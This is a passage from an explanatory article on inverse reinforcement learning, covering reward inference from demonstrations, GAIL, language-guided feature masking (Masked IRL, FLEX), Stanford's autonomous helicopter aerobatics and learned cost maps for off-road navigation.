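Suppose a person often carries coffee across a table. The short route passes a laptop with a wooden bowl beside it, and a detour avoids both. To protect the laptop, the person takes the detour on 90% of trips. The engineer has listed two features, the detour's extra length and passing close to the bowl, but forgot the laptop.

Suppose other recordings have already set the reward for the extra length at −1. Under the maximum entropy model, a 90% share means the detour's total reward is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the direct path's. The algorithm therefore gives passing the bowl a reward of about −3.2, and the model's prediction now matches the share in the recordings exactly.

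Then somebody moves the bowl to the other side of the table, next to the detour. The person still takes the detour 90% of the time. But under the inferred reward, the short way is now worth 0 and the detour −4.2, so a robot with this reward carries coffee past the laptop. More recordings from the original table would only have increased the algorithm's confidence in the wrong reward.

Adding the laptop to the list would not be enough. As long as the two objects stand together, the recordings determine only the sum of their rewards, −3.2. An algorithm that slightly penalises large squared weights will split this equally, giving each object about −1.6. When the bowl moves, the short route past the laptop is worth −1.6 and the detour −2.6, so the robot still takes the short route.

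From 2010 to 2016, researchers mostly tried to get the right features into the reward. Telling those features apart from ones that merely occur alongside them takes more evidence, which some researchers have recently looked for in language.

### Combining simple features

A weighted sum can fail even if every relevant property is on the list. Suppose a cup near the laptop is bad only when it is full. A full cup far from the laptop and an empty cup near it are both fine, so "full" and "near" must each have a weight of zero. The sum then can't penalise a full cup near the laptop.

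Sergey Levine, Zoran Popović and Vladlen Koltun addressed this in 2010 with an algorithm that constructs its own features. The engineer supplies a long list of simple components, such as "the cup is full" and "the laptop is within 30 centimetres", and the algorithm joins them with "and" when the combination helps explain the demonstrator's choices. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes the general scheme as alternating between refining the features with the weights fixed and refitting the weights with the features fixed, using the demonstrations in both steps.

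In 2011 the same three researchers let the reward be any reasonably smooth function of the features. They used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby points tend to have similar values. If the reward is −3 at 20 centimetres from the laptop, it is probably close to −3 at 22 centimetres, but we learn little about the reward at two metres. The method also estimates how strongly the reward depends on each feature, so it can ignore irrelevant ones.

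Both methods still start from a list of properties that an engineer has drawn up, and neither would have discovered the forgotten laptop.

### Neural-network rewards

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Markus Wulfmeier and others, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that takes in a description of a state and returns its reward. As in the taxi study, training compares the model's predictions with the recordings. If the model predicts too many visits to a patch of ground, the algorithm works backwards through the network to find how to change each parameter to lower the reward there. Because the same parameters produce the reward for every patch, patches that look similar get lower rewards too.

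On a public benchmark the network did about as well as the best existing methods, and it did better on a new benchmark in which the true reward depended on interactions between features. The researchers also used convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of a map. If the states form a regular grid, these layers let the network find spatial patterns without anyone preparing features. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) uses a similar design for docking a boat. The largest network of this kind is probably the route model behind Google Maps, which has 360 million parameters according to Rawat and Rust.

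Predicting the visits still requires planning with known dynamics. That is feasible on a map, but much harder for a robot arm that has to slide a plate into a rack.

### Estimating the normalising sum

On a road network, an algorithm can compute the maximum entropy model's Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all paths, by working backwards from the destination. This is harder for a robot arm, which moves continuously and so has infinitely many possible motions. The backward calculation also requires the dynamics, which nobody knows exactly once objects are in contact.

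Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from motions that the robot actually tries. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Their estimate from M sampled motions is

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τj)) / q(τj),

where c(τj) is the total cost of motion τj and q(τj) is the probability with which the robot's current controller produces it. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the robot tries some motions more often than others.

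The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on q. Suppose there are 100 possible motions, and exp(−c) is 50 for one good motion and 0.5 for each of the other 99, so Z is 99.5. If the robot tries ten different motions at random, it has a 90% chance of missing the good one and estimating Z at 50. If it does find the good one, it estimates 545. If the robot instead tries the good motion half the time, even a single sample gives an estimate of 100 or 99. Useful samples therefore come from a robot that already performs the task well, but how well it performs depends on the cost, which is still unknown.

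Finn and colleagues solve this by improving the cost and the controller together:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the resulting motions to a pool.
2. Adjust the cost network to make the demonstrations cheaper relative to the motions in the pool.
3. Fit simple local models of the dynamics to the latest motions, and use them to improve the controller slightly under the new cost.
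4. Repeat, and at the end keep both the cost and the controller.

Earlier methods solved a complete planning problem for each candidate reward. Here the controller takes only a small step each time.

A network with thousands of parameters can fit 30 demonstrations in many ways, so the researchers added two penalties, one for costs that fluctuate sharply along a motion and one for costs that rise noticeably as a demonstration goes on. The second suits tasks that consist of reaching a final state. Both penalties reflect the researchers' assumptions about the task, like the preference for simple rewards in Ng and Russell's linear programme.

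The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. One task was to put a plate gently into a dish rack. With a cost the researchers had written by hand, the robot had been so rough that it cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds from one cup into another. They compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that also uses samples but doesn't improve how it draws them.

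| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Controller learned together with the cost | New controller trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, simpler cost | 0% | 0% | – |

Pouring required the network, since the simpler cost never worked. But the learned cost was much less useful than the controller. When the researchers reused the finished cost to train a new controller for new cup positions, that controller succeeded only about a third of the time. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest that an engineer can keep the controller and discard the cost.

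The method also did not entirely remove the need to choose features. For the plate, the cost network received the gripper's position and speed relative to the target slot, so the designers had already chosen the quantities that mattered for the motion. For the almonds, a separate network first reduced the camera images to a few points. The researchers also tried to learn a cost directly from pixels, but the recordings were consistent with too many possible costs.

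### Imitation with a classifier

Computing a cost function may be wasted effort if an engineer is going to discard it. Ho and Ermon (2016) start from this objection in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and look for a way to learn the policy directly.

Ho and Ermon use the occupancy measure of a policy, which is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. It is equivalent to feature expectations with a separate feature for every state-action pair, and no two policies have the same occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon prove that if the reward can be any function at all, with no preference for simple ones, then maximum causal entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Learning a reward and then training a policy on it therefore gives the same result as matching occupancy measures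 directly.

Exact matching would be useless in practice. A few recordings cover only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and the robot would have to avoid all the others. Ho and Ermon therefore measure the mismatch more tolerantly, with a classifier, a second neural network that guesses whether a given state and action came from the robot or from the demonstrator. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, repeats these steps:

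1. Run the robot's current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the classifier D to give numbers near 1 for the robot's pairs and near 0 for the demonstrator's.
3. Treat log D(s, a) as the cost of taking action a in state s, and change the policy slightly to lower its expected total cost.

The two-room example shows one round of this. The demonstrator starts on the left, presses "go" and then stays in the right room. With γ = 0.9, its occupancy is 1 for "go" on the left and 9 for "stay" on the right. The robot begins by choosing between the two buttons at random. For each pair of room and button, the best possible classifier returns the robot's share of the combined occupancy.

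| Room and button | Demonstrator | Robot | Classifier | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, "go" | 1 | 2.75 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| Left, "stay" | 0 | 2.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, "stay" | 9 | 2.25 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Right, "go" | 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 |

Staying in the right room has by far the lowest cost, so the robot's next policy spends more time there. Because the robot minimises its total cost over time, it also learns to press "go" in the left room. This is an advantage over behavioural cloning. A van that drifts towards the edge of the road enters states that the classifier associates with the robot. Those states have a high cost, so the van learns to steer back.

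As the robot improves, the classifier has more trouble distinguishing it from the demonstrator. Once the two occupancy measures are equal, the robot's share is one half for every pair that occurs, so the classifier returns 0.5 and the cost is always −0.69. The classifier has no training data for the two button presses that neither the robot nor the demonstrator makes. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which changes the classifier to obtain a reward meant for transfer, notes that GAIL's classifier ideally ends up at 0.5 for all states and actions. The reward is then constant, so every policy is equally good in a task that never ends. The classifier is useful during training because it measures how the robot still differs from the demonstrator, but its output never describes what the demonstrator wanted. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective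 on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as IRL.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from programs that had learned each task from its true cost. Its policies almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. On the hardest task, making a simulated humanoid run, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Ho and Ermon also tried matching feature expectations and the game-theoretic method, both with rewards limited to weighted sums of features. Both did worse than acting at random on a task with a four-legged robot. Cloning did better than GAIL on only one task, reaching with a simple arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

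GAIL's weakness is that it needs a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon report that the robot had to try about as many actions as the demonstrator had needed to learn the task from the true cost function. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but a real robot would wear out or break things.

### Language models that mark what matters

None of these methods can determine whether the bowl or the laptop matters if the two always appear together. A flexible network may do worse than a short list of features because it can fit more irrelevant details. The person could resolve the ambiguity by saying "stay away from the laptop".

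*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines such instructions with demonstrations. A robot arm hands over a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each state: twelve for the position and rotation of the gripper, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. The language model GPT-4o takes the instruction and a description of these numbers, and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The resulting list is the mask, m.

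A neural network computes the reward r(s | ℓ) of state s under instruction ℓ. It learns from the demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL, with an added penalty called the masking loss:

L_mask = E[ Σ over states s, Σ over numbers j of (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| ]

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its j-th number, and the average is over the demonstrations. Suppose the instruction is to avoid the laptop, and the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant. If shifting that position changes the reward by 0.4, the loss grows by 0.4. Shifting the laptop adds nothing to the loss, because its mask value m is 1. Training minimises the ordinary IRL loss plus λ times the masking loss, where λ was 10 in simulation and 1 on the real arm.

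With the penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still override the mask when the language model makes a mistake. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero before they reach the network would prevent this, because the network would never receive the deleted values. The difference matters because the masks contained errors. Given clear instructions, the language model found every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were not.

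People also give vague instructions, such as "stay away". Another language model, GPT-5, then compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person might have meant. If the demonstration curves around the laptop, the person probably meant "stay away from the laptop". The suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time.

In simulation, the researchers defined 242 preferences by making each of five features good, bad or irrelevant. They trained the network on 40 preferences, adapted it to 30 new ones, and tested how often it picked the better of two motions. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. A network that received the instruction but no mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

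Two experts guided the real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The researchers then tested the learned reward on preferences not in the training data, and measured how much worse the motion it scored highest was than the best one available. This loss was 44.8% lower than without masks, and 59.4% lower when the researchers supplied the correct masks. But they only used the reward to choose among motions that people had already recorded. The test shows that the reward can rank human motions. It does not show whether the arm would move well if it planned its own.

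### Correcting the features one sentence at a time

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents a system called FLEX, from a group led by Andreea Bobu at MIT, who also worked on Masked IRL. It returns to a weighted sum, but lets the user change the list of features by typing corrections. After each correction, a language model carries out up to three edits:

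1. Add. If no existing feature covers the correction, the model proposes a new one and writes the code to compute it.
2. Generalise. The model states the probable intention behind the correction and widens features to fit it, for example from distance to the laptop to distance to any electronic device.
3. Mask. The model considers each feature separately and removes those that no longer matter.

Maximum entropy IRL then finds the weights from demonstrations.

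In one test sequence, correct behaviour conceals a missing feature. A simulated arm carrying coffee has learned to avoid a laptop. When somebody puts a phone next to the laptop, the arm stays clear of both, so the user is satisfied. But the arm has no feature for the phone and avoids it only because the laptop is beside it. The user has no reason to mention the phone until the laptop is gone and the arm passes over the phone.

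The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives. One could only add features, another started with a long list and could only remove them, and the third asked the language model once for a complete new list. The table shows the results for four of seven scenarios on a small grid. A reward of 1 is the best possible and 0 is the worst.

| Method | Adding needed | Generalising needed | Removing needed | All three needed |
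|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In trials that tested each type of edit separately, the language model made the wrong change 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when removing. In longer simulations with a robot arm, FLEX found the true reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other systems got worse with more corrections.

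Twelve people then compared FLEX with the add-only and remove-only systems, giving each system five successive corrections. They watched a simulated arm because some of the rival systems moved erratically. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both rivals for understanding what they meant. FLEX also scored significantly higher than the add-only system for doing the task and for leaving other things unchanged, but the differences in ease of use were too small to be conclusive. The researchers later combined the participants' sentences with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence of corrections.

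### What still comes from behaviour

In FLEX, the demonstrations determine only the weights. The user's sentence and the language model together determine what those weights apply to, and the extension of protection from laptops to phones comes from the model. Chu (2026), in *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*, reports that Nathan Dennler, one of the developers, attributes this to the models' training on many texts by people who spilled coffee on a computer or dropped a phone in water. Those texts are evidence about people in general, and the FLEX researchers acknowledge that the approach breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Somebody who cares more about the wooden bowl, perhaps because it was a present, would have to say so.

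Masked IRL leaves more to be learned from the demonstrations. The language model selects which numbers may affect the reward, and the network learns from behaviour how they affect it. This division is less clear when instructions are vague, because the language model also interprets the demonstration. In *GRACE*, a language model writes the entire reward as a program, based on an expert's recordings. An engineer can read the program, which makes it easier to check than a neural network. *ELEMENTAL* divides the work more like FLEX does, with language and visual demonstrations guiding the choice of features and IRL balancing their weights.

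Engineers also still supply more of the information than the results might suggest. The nineteen numbers in Masked IRL already included the laptop's position, and a mask could not have added it if it had been missing. The FLEX simulator came with a list of each object's properties, which described both the laptop and the phone as "electronic" and "metal". The language model had to identify "electronic" as the property that mattered, but that property was already on the list. The experimenters had also decided that the simulated user wanted to protect electronics, and they assigned preferences to the study's participants in advance. The tests therefore show that a language model can recover a widely shared preference from a short sentence. They provide much less evidence about how well it would recover an unusual preference that a person had never put into words.

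## What did inferred rewards contribute to autonomous helicopter flight?

Between 2006 and 2010, a group at Stanford University taught remote-controlled helicopters to fly aerobatics using recordings of human pilots. Later accounts present this as a success of inverse reinforcement learning. The group learned three things from the pilots: a model of how the helicopter moves, the path it should follow, and the weights given to each kind of error. Only the path and the weights are part of the reward, and the researchers set the weights largely by hand.

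### Why aerobatics is hard to fly and hard to score

A helicopter's main rotor pushes only along its own axis, so the helicopter has to tilt to move sideways. The pilot has four controls. Two tilt the helicopter forwards or sideways, one turns it using the tail rotor, and one changes the thrust by changing the angle of the main rotor's blades. Their effects depend on how the helicopter is already moving. For example, the same blade angle gives more lift in forward flight than in a hover. The rotor also stirs up air that affects the flight and is hard to measure. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, note that no textbook model accurately predicts a helicopter's motion from its dimensions and specifications, although such models exist for most fixed-wing aircraft.

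In a forward flip, the helicopter turns 360 degrees nose first, ideally while staying in place. A quarter of the way round, the rotor's thrust is horizontal, so nothing holds the helicopter up. Once it is upside down, it has to reverse the angle of its blades to regain height while it keeps turning. No helicopter can do this without leaving its place, so a target that requires it to turn on the spot is impossible to meet. A realistic target needs a position, an orientation and a speed for every moment, and these must be physically compatible.

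The designer must also weigh different errors against each other. The Stanford controllers minimised a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control movements. In a one-step version, suppose the helicopter is a distance e from its target and a control movement u reduces this to e − u. The penalty is q(e − u)² + ru², which is smallest when u = e × q/(q + r). The controller corrects half of the error at once if the weights q and r are equal, and 90% if q is nine times r. A controller that corrects this strongly also reacts to measurement errors, and the ground cameras used for aerobatic flights located the helicopter only to within about 25 centimetres.

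### A dynamics model from five minutes of flight

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reported the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed, and the first autonomous funnels. In a roll, the helicopter turns about its long axis. In a funnel, it flies sideways in a circle, steeply pitched, with its tail or nose always pointing at the centre.

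A standard reinforcement learning method would have tried out unfamiliar actions to learn their effects, and crashed. Instead, a pilot flew upright for five minutes, moving each of the four controls back and forth at varying speeds. The researchers used the recording to fit equations for the helicopter's accelerations. The one for rolling is

roll acceleration = B × roll rate + C × left–right control + D + noise,

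and linear regression gives the values of B, C and D. The equations describe forces relative to the helicopter's body. Apart from gravity, which the model handles separately, these forces don't depend on which way up the helicopter is. A model fitted to upright flight can therefore predict inverted flight as well.

The researchers computed a controller for this model and tested it first in simulation and then in the air. If the helicopter flew badly, they added the new flight data to the model and tried again. The first model was good enough for flips and rolls. For funnels, they also used recordings of the pilot flying them and went through two rounds of improvement.

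In one funnel, the helicopter flew with its tail pointing inwards for 80 seconds, circling at 5.3 metres per second with a radius of 5 metres. Over twelve circuits, the root mean square error, a measure of typical error, was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. According to the researchers, expert pilots can fly this accurately for one or two circuits at most.

### Twenty-four weights, chosen by hand

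The reward for these flights had 24 features, all of them squared quantities. These quantities were the errors in position, orientation and speed, the errors accumulated over time, the control inputs, and the changes in those inputs from one step to the next.

To find the weights, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and applied Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, which is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the demonstrator but not to recover the demonstrator's reward. Flying with the weights it produced was often unsafe. The researchers don't explain why, but the algorithm produces a mixture of policies, and some of them may be bad. A single bad policy can destroy a helicopter, though it does little harm in a driving simulator.

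The researchers therefore chose the weights themselves. They compared the controller's flight with the pilot's, raised or lowered the weights of the features that differed most, and repeated this a few times. They say this follows the philosophy of the algorithm, but not its strict formulation.

For the flip, the researchers spent about an hour setting the reward weights by hand, until the controller could flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated under this controller but not in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty for changes in the control inputs, which gave the final controller. They used the same weights for the rolls. For these two manoeuvres, comparison with the pilot led to one reported correction in a reward that people had otherwise written.

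Other parts of the reward came from control engineering, such as the penalty for accumulated error, a standard way to counter a steady disturbance like wind. When the researchers left out accumulated heading error, the funnels were off by 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed completely. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers credit apprenticeship learning algorithms with determining the reward, but their account of the procedure shows that people made the final choices.

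### Inferring the flight the pilot intended

The researchers had also written the target paths for the 2006 manoeuvres by hand. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) report in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* that this approach repeatedly failed for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter hangs with its tail down and pitches quickly back and forth, like an upside-down pendulum. They instead got the path from an expert pilot's demonstrations. These were imperfect too, but in different ways each time, so several of them together could reveal the path he was trying to fly.

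Averaging the recordings moment by moment would not work. Suppose a pilot takes 2 seconds per flip in one recording and 2.5 seconds in another. After 5 seconds, the helicopter is upside down in the first and upright in the second, so their average matches neither. Even when the timing matches, the average path may be physically impossible.

Coates and colleagues treat each recording as a noisy, unevenly timed copy of one hidden path, the flight the pilot intended. Their model has two main equations:

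z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + d(j) + noise

Here z(t) is the intended state of the helicopter and its controls at time t, and f is a rough dynamics model. The correction b(t) allows for errors the rough model makes in every recording. In the second equation, y(j) is the j-th measurement in a recording, τ(j) is the corresponding moment in the intended flight, and d(j) is the pilot's slow, unintended drift in position. The first equation keeps the inferred path close to one the helicopter can fly, and the second keeps it close to the recordings.

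Neither the path nor the timing is known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Spread each recording evenly along the hidden path.
2. With this timing fixed, estimate the path by combining the recordings with the predictions of the dynamics model.
3. Re-estimate how noisy each source of information is.
4. With the path fixed, find the best timing for each recording separately, using dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that stretches and compresses a recording to fit a pattern.
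5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

The researchers have no guarantee that this finds the best solution, but they report that it worked very well in practice.

Averaging partly explains why the result can be better than any single demonstration. If each of five recordings is off by 1 metre in an independent random direction, their average is typically off by about 0.45 metres. The path inferred from the recorded loops was rounder and more consistent than the pilot's own, although nobody had specified that loops should be round.

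Mistakes that the pilot makes every time don't average out. If wind pushes every flip northwards, an algorithm using only the recordings would infer that the pilot meant to go north. The researchers therefore added the kind of advice a novice pilot would get: flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place, and loops should lie in a vertical plane. The algorithm treats this advice as another noisy measurement of the hidden path. Some of the improvement on the pilot's flying therefore came from this advice rather than from inference from his behaviour.

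Aligning the recordings also improved the dynamics model. In parts of the first 40 seconds of an airshow, the rough model's predictions of vertical acceleration were off by about one to two times the acceleration due to gravity. Alignment let the researchers see at which point in the manoeuvre each error occurred and fit a separate model for every moment, giving the most weight to data from nearby moments. With a typical setting, data from one second away had 37% of the full weight and data from two seconds away had 2%.

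With the new path and models, the helicopter flew a tic-toc on its first attempt. During rolls, its position varied with a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with about 4.6 metres for the 2006 controller, and it used less thrust. It also flew a complete airshow of manoeuvres in rapid sequence. The root mean square position error was 3.29 metres on the first autonomous attempt and fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers added data from the helicopter's own flights to the dynamics model.

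The comparison with 2006 can't show how much of the gain came from the inferred path, because the new system also had a more accurate model of the helicopter's dynamics and recalculated its plan 20 times a second during flight. In calm weather, the helicopter could later complete an airshow without this replanning, though less accurately. The path and the better model therefore probably account for most of the improvement, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

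### Airshows, landings and chaos

By 2010, the group could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. They started with 20 minutes of general flight data, which they used for every manoeuvre. The pilot then demonstrated the new manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers gave the algorithm roughly the five best recordings. Finally, they chose a reward that penalised departures from the inferred path and computed the controller.

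Abbeel and colleagues reported in 2010 that a fairly wide range of rewards worked well, and suggested that this was because the helicopter could very nearly fly the inferred path. This is plausible because the reward penalised departures from the intended states, controls and changes in controls. If the helicopter can follow the path exactly, all of these penalties are zero, so the same flight is best whatever their weights. The weights then matter only for correcting disturbances such as gusts. If the path is impossible, some error is unavoidable, and the weights determine whether the helicopter, for example, loses height or turns too slowly. A good path therefore removed much of the problem of choosing weights, which had taken so much hand-tuning in 2006.

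The group used demonstrations differently for autorotation, the emergency procedure for landing without engine power. The helicopter glides down while the airflow keeps its rotor turning, then pitches up to slow down and settles on the ground. For the glide, the researchers set a forward speed of 8 metres per second, a descent of 5 metres per second and a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute, all typical of the pilot's glides. For the pitch-up, they used the pilot's best demonstration, slowed down so that it ended with no horizontal speed. All 25 autonomous landings were gentle and caused no damage.

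They slowed the demonstration down because the computer could measure rotor speed more accurately than the pilot and didn't need so much forward speed. The pilot could judge height more accurately, so he preferred to arrive fast and use that speed at the last moment to keep the rotor turning. Even if they had inferred his intended landing perfectly, it would have been a riskier target for the computer. Russell's 1998 formulation of the problem included the agent's sensory inputs among the required data, and here the difference in those inputs affected which flight was best.

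In chaos, often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis at more than 300 degrees per second. The pilot demonstrated only ordinary flips. The researchers removed the spin from the dynamics model and the reward, so the controller only had to keep the rotor flipping as before. They then added a spin of 320 degrees per second. The path from the flips thus helped with a manoeuvre that nobody had demonstrated, but the researchers had to decide which part of the path to reuse.

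### Did inferring a reward make the flights possible?

*Technical Perspective*, a 2009 commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the helicopter work as inverse reinforcement learning. It says the reward was "not known even to the experimenters" and was implicit in the pilot's behaviour. Course slides on Abbeel and Ng's method list helicopter flight among the previously unsolved problems that apprenticeship learning made solvable, and show a box marked "Learn R" between the pilot's flight and the controller.

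The commentary divides the reward into which trajectories are desirable and how to penalise departures from them. For the tic-tocs and airshows, the group inferred the desirable trajectories but chose the penalties itself. The inference was a substantial contribution, since the group's attempts with a hand-written tic-toc path had failed. For the 2006 flips and rolls, the group wrote the path as well as choosing the penalties. The claim that an inferred reward made the flights possible is therefore fair for the later aerobatics only if a target path counts as a reward, and it doesn't fit the earlier flips and rolls.

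Whether path inference counts as inverse reinforcement learning is partly a matter of definition. The 2010 account describes it under the heading of learning a reward function, but also distinguishes the work from inverse reinforcement learning, which "extracts a reward function (rather than a trajectory)". The distinction matters in practice because a path specifies what to do during one manoeuvre, but not how the pilot would trade height against speed in a situation where the path doesn't apply. For longer missions, the researchers suggested building a library of learned manoeuvres and letting a separate planner put them in order.

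The commentary is more convincing when it compares the work with behavioural cloning. In a 1992 project to fly a small plane, policies cloned from an expert handled unfamiliar states poorly, as cloned policies usually do, whereas the Stanford helicopter had a dynamics model and a target to return to. This is good evidence for using a reward instead of copying actions, but weaker evidence for inferring the reward, because a hand-written reward offers the same advantage if the target is flyable.

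### Aerobatic drones in 2025 and 2026

Quadrotors, drones with four rotors, can now learn difficult aerobatics from hand-written rewards, without demonstrations. In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one entirely in simulation and then repeatedly flew it upside down through a moving gate, which they describe as the first feat of its kind. People specify only a series of waypoints, each with a position and a tilt.

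The reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

- a reward for passing a waypoint, which is larger the closer the drone comes to the desired position and tilt;
- a penalty for fast rotation;
- a penalty for changing the commands abruptly, much like the one that stopped the Stanford helicopter from oscillating;
- a penalty for pointing away from the direction of flight.

The last term makes the drone fly more like a human pilot and helps with filming from on board. The designers wrote this term by hand, although in principle they could have used inverse reinforcement learning to infer such a preference from pilots' flights.

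The drone doesn't need a demonstrated path because the learning algorithm finds a flyable one between the waypoints by trial and error. This takes a lot of practice, since the drone earns the main reward only when it completes a manoeuvre. Han and colleagues therefore start training close to a waypoint, where success is easy, and gradually move the starting points further away. They also vary the simulated physics at random so the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and a real drone. The Stanford group couldn't have trained a real helicopter this way because it would have crashed repeatedly, and the group's early model was too inaccurate for the most aggressive manoeuvres.

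Other recent drone projects also use hand-written rewards. *AirGym* (2025), a platform for training drones, has a hovering reward with adjustable parameters and eight terms, including position, energy use, smoothness and heading. *E2E-Fly* (2026) describes the usual reward for drone racing as a heavily weighted term for progress, a large penalty for crashing and a bonus for success.

Some researchers still use demonstrations. Han and colleagues mention an earlier aerobatic drone that learned by imitation, but it depended on good demonstrations and on reference paths computed in advance. According to *E2E-Fly*, there is also still no systematic guideline for designing rewards.

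## How well has the method worked for robots and vehicles finding their way?

Designers of aerobatic drones can get by with a few hand-written reward terms, but ordinary navigation often involves more trade-offs. Designers of an off-road vehicle, for example, must decide how far it should push through dense bushes to avoid a small ditch. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, observe that people are good at driving over such ground but bad at explaining their preferences. Routes are also easy to record, so navigation is a natural use for IRL.

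Most such navigation systems follow the design of maximum margin planning, in which IRL learns the costs and a planner looks for the route with the lowest total cost. Perception software describes each patch of ground by measurements such as slope, colour and plant height, and the learned cost function turns these into one number. Early off-road robots instead labelled all ground as either passable or impassable, which left no intermediate rating for tall grass. For a car in traffic, the cost applies to a manoeuvre, such as slowing gently over the next few seconds, instead of a patch of ground.

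### One update on a small map

Silver and colleagues learn costs with an algorithm called LEARCH, which extends maximum margin planning to costs that are not weighted sums of features. A map of nine cells can show how it works. A robot starts at the bottom left and has to reach the bottom right. It can move up, down, left or right, and the cost of its path is the sum of the costs of the cells it enters.

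| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Track | Track | Track |
| Middle | Track | Bushes | Track |
| Bottom | Start (track) | Bushes | Goal (track) |

A driver demonstrates the task by following the track all the way round, which means entering six cells. Every cell costs 1 at first, so the planner goes straight through the bushes at the bottom for a total of 2. The algorithm then makes an update:

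1. Count the cells of each terrain on both routes. The driver entered six cells of track. The planner's route enters one of bushes and one of track.
2. Mark terrain that is more common on the driver's route for a lower cost, and terrain that is more common on the planner's route for a higher one.
3. Multiply the costs to be raised by a fixed factor and divide the costs to be lowered by the same factor. Here the factor is 1.65.
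4. Plan again with the new costs.

| | Track | Bushes | Driver's route | Straight through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| After one update | 0.61 | 1.65 | 3.64 | 2.26 |
| After two updates | 0.37 | 2.72 | 2.20 | 3.09 |

After two updates the driver's route is the cheapest, so the planner follows it. Multiplying instead of adding keeps every cost above zero, as route planners require. (The full algorithm also gives the planner a bonus for leaving the driver's route, as maximum margin planning does, and so demands a wider gap.)

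Each cell of real ground has dozens of measurements rather than a label such as "bushes". The algorithm fits a function that predicts from these measurements whether a cell's cost should go up or down. Cells with similar measurements get similar changes, so the learned costs also apply to ground where nobody has driven.

In the example, the algorithm assigns a cell of bushes 7.4 times the cost of a cell of track. The driver's detour shows only that the ratio is above 5. The algorithm stopped at 7.4 because that was the first ratio it reached that reproduced the driver's route, and a different step size would have led to a different ratio.

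### Off-road driving with Crusher

Silver and colleagues used this method on Crusher, an autonomous vehicle that can cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Crusher plans with two sources of information. Before a run, it receives a cost map made from satellite or aerial data. During the run, its cameras and laser scanners provide a more detailed map of the ground nearby. The researchers learned a separate cost function for each source.

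Human drivers make mistakes, and some of these can distort the learned costs. Suppose a driver curves across a field and enters 12 cells of grass where a straight line would enter 10. The curve has a higher total cost than the line at any positive cost for grass, so the updates keep lowering the cost of grass towards zero. The researchers therefore gave the cells on the two routes equal total weight, so that in the field the updates raising and lowering the cost of grass cancel exactly. They also let the algorithm replace the driver's route with the best one inside a narrow corridor around it, which smooths out small wobbles.

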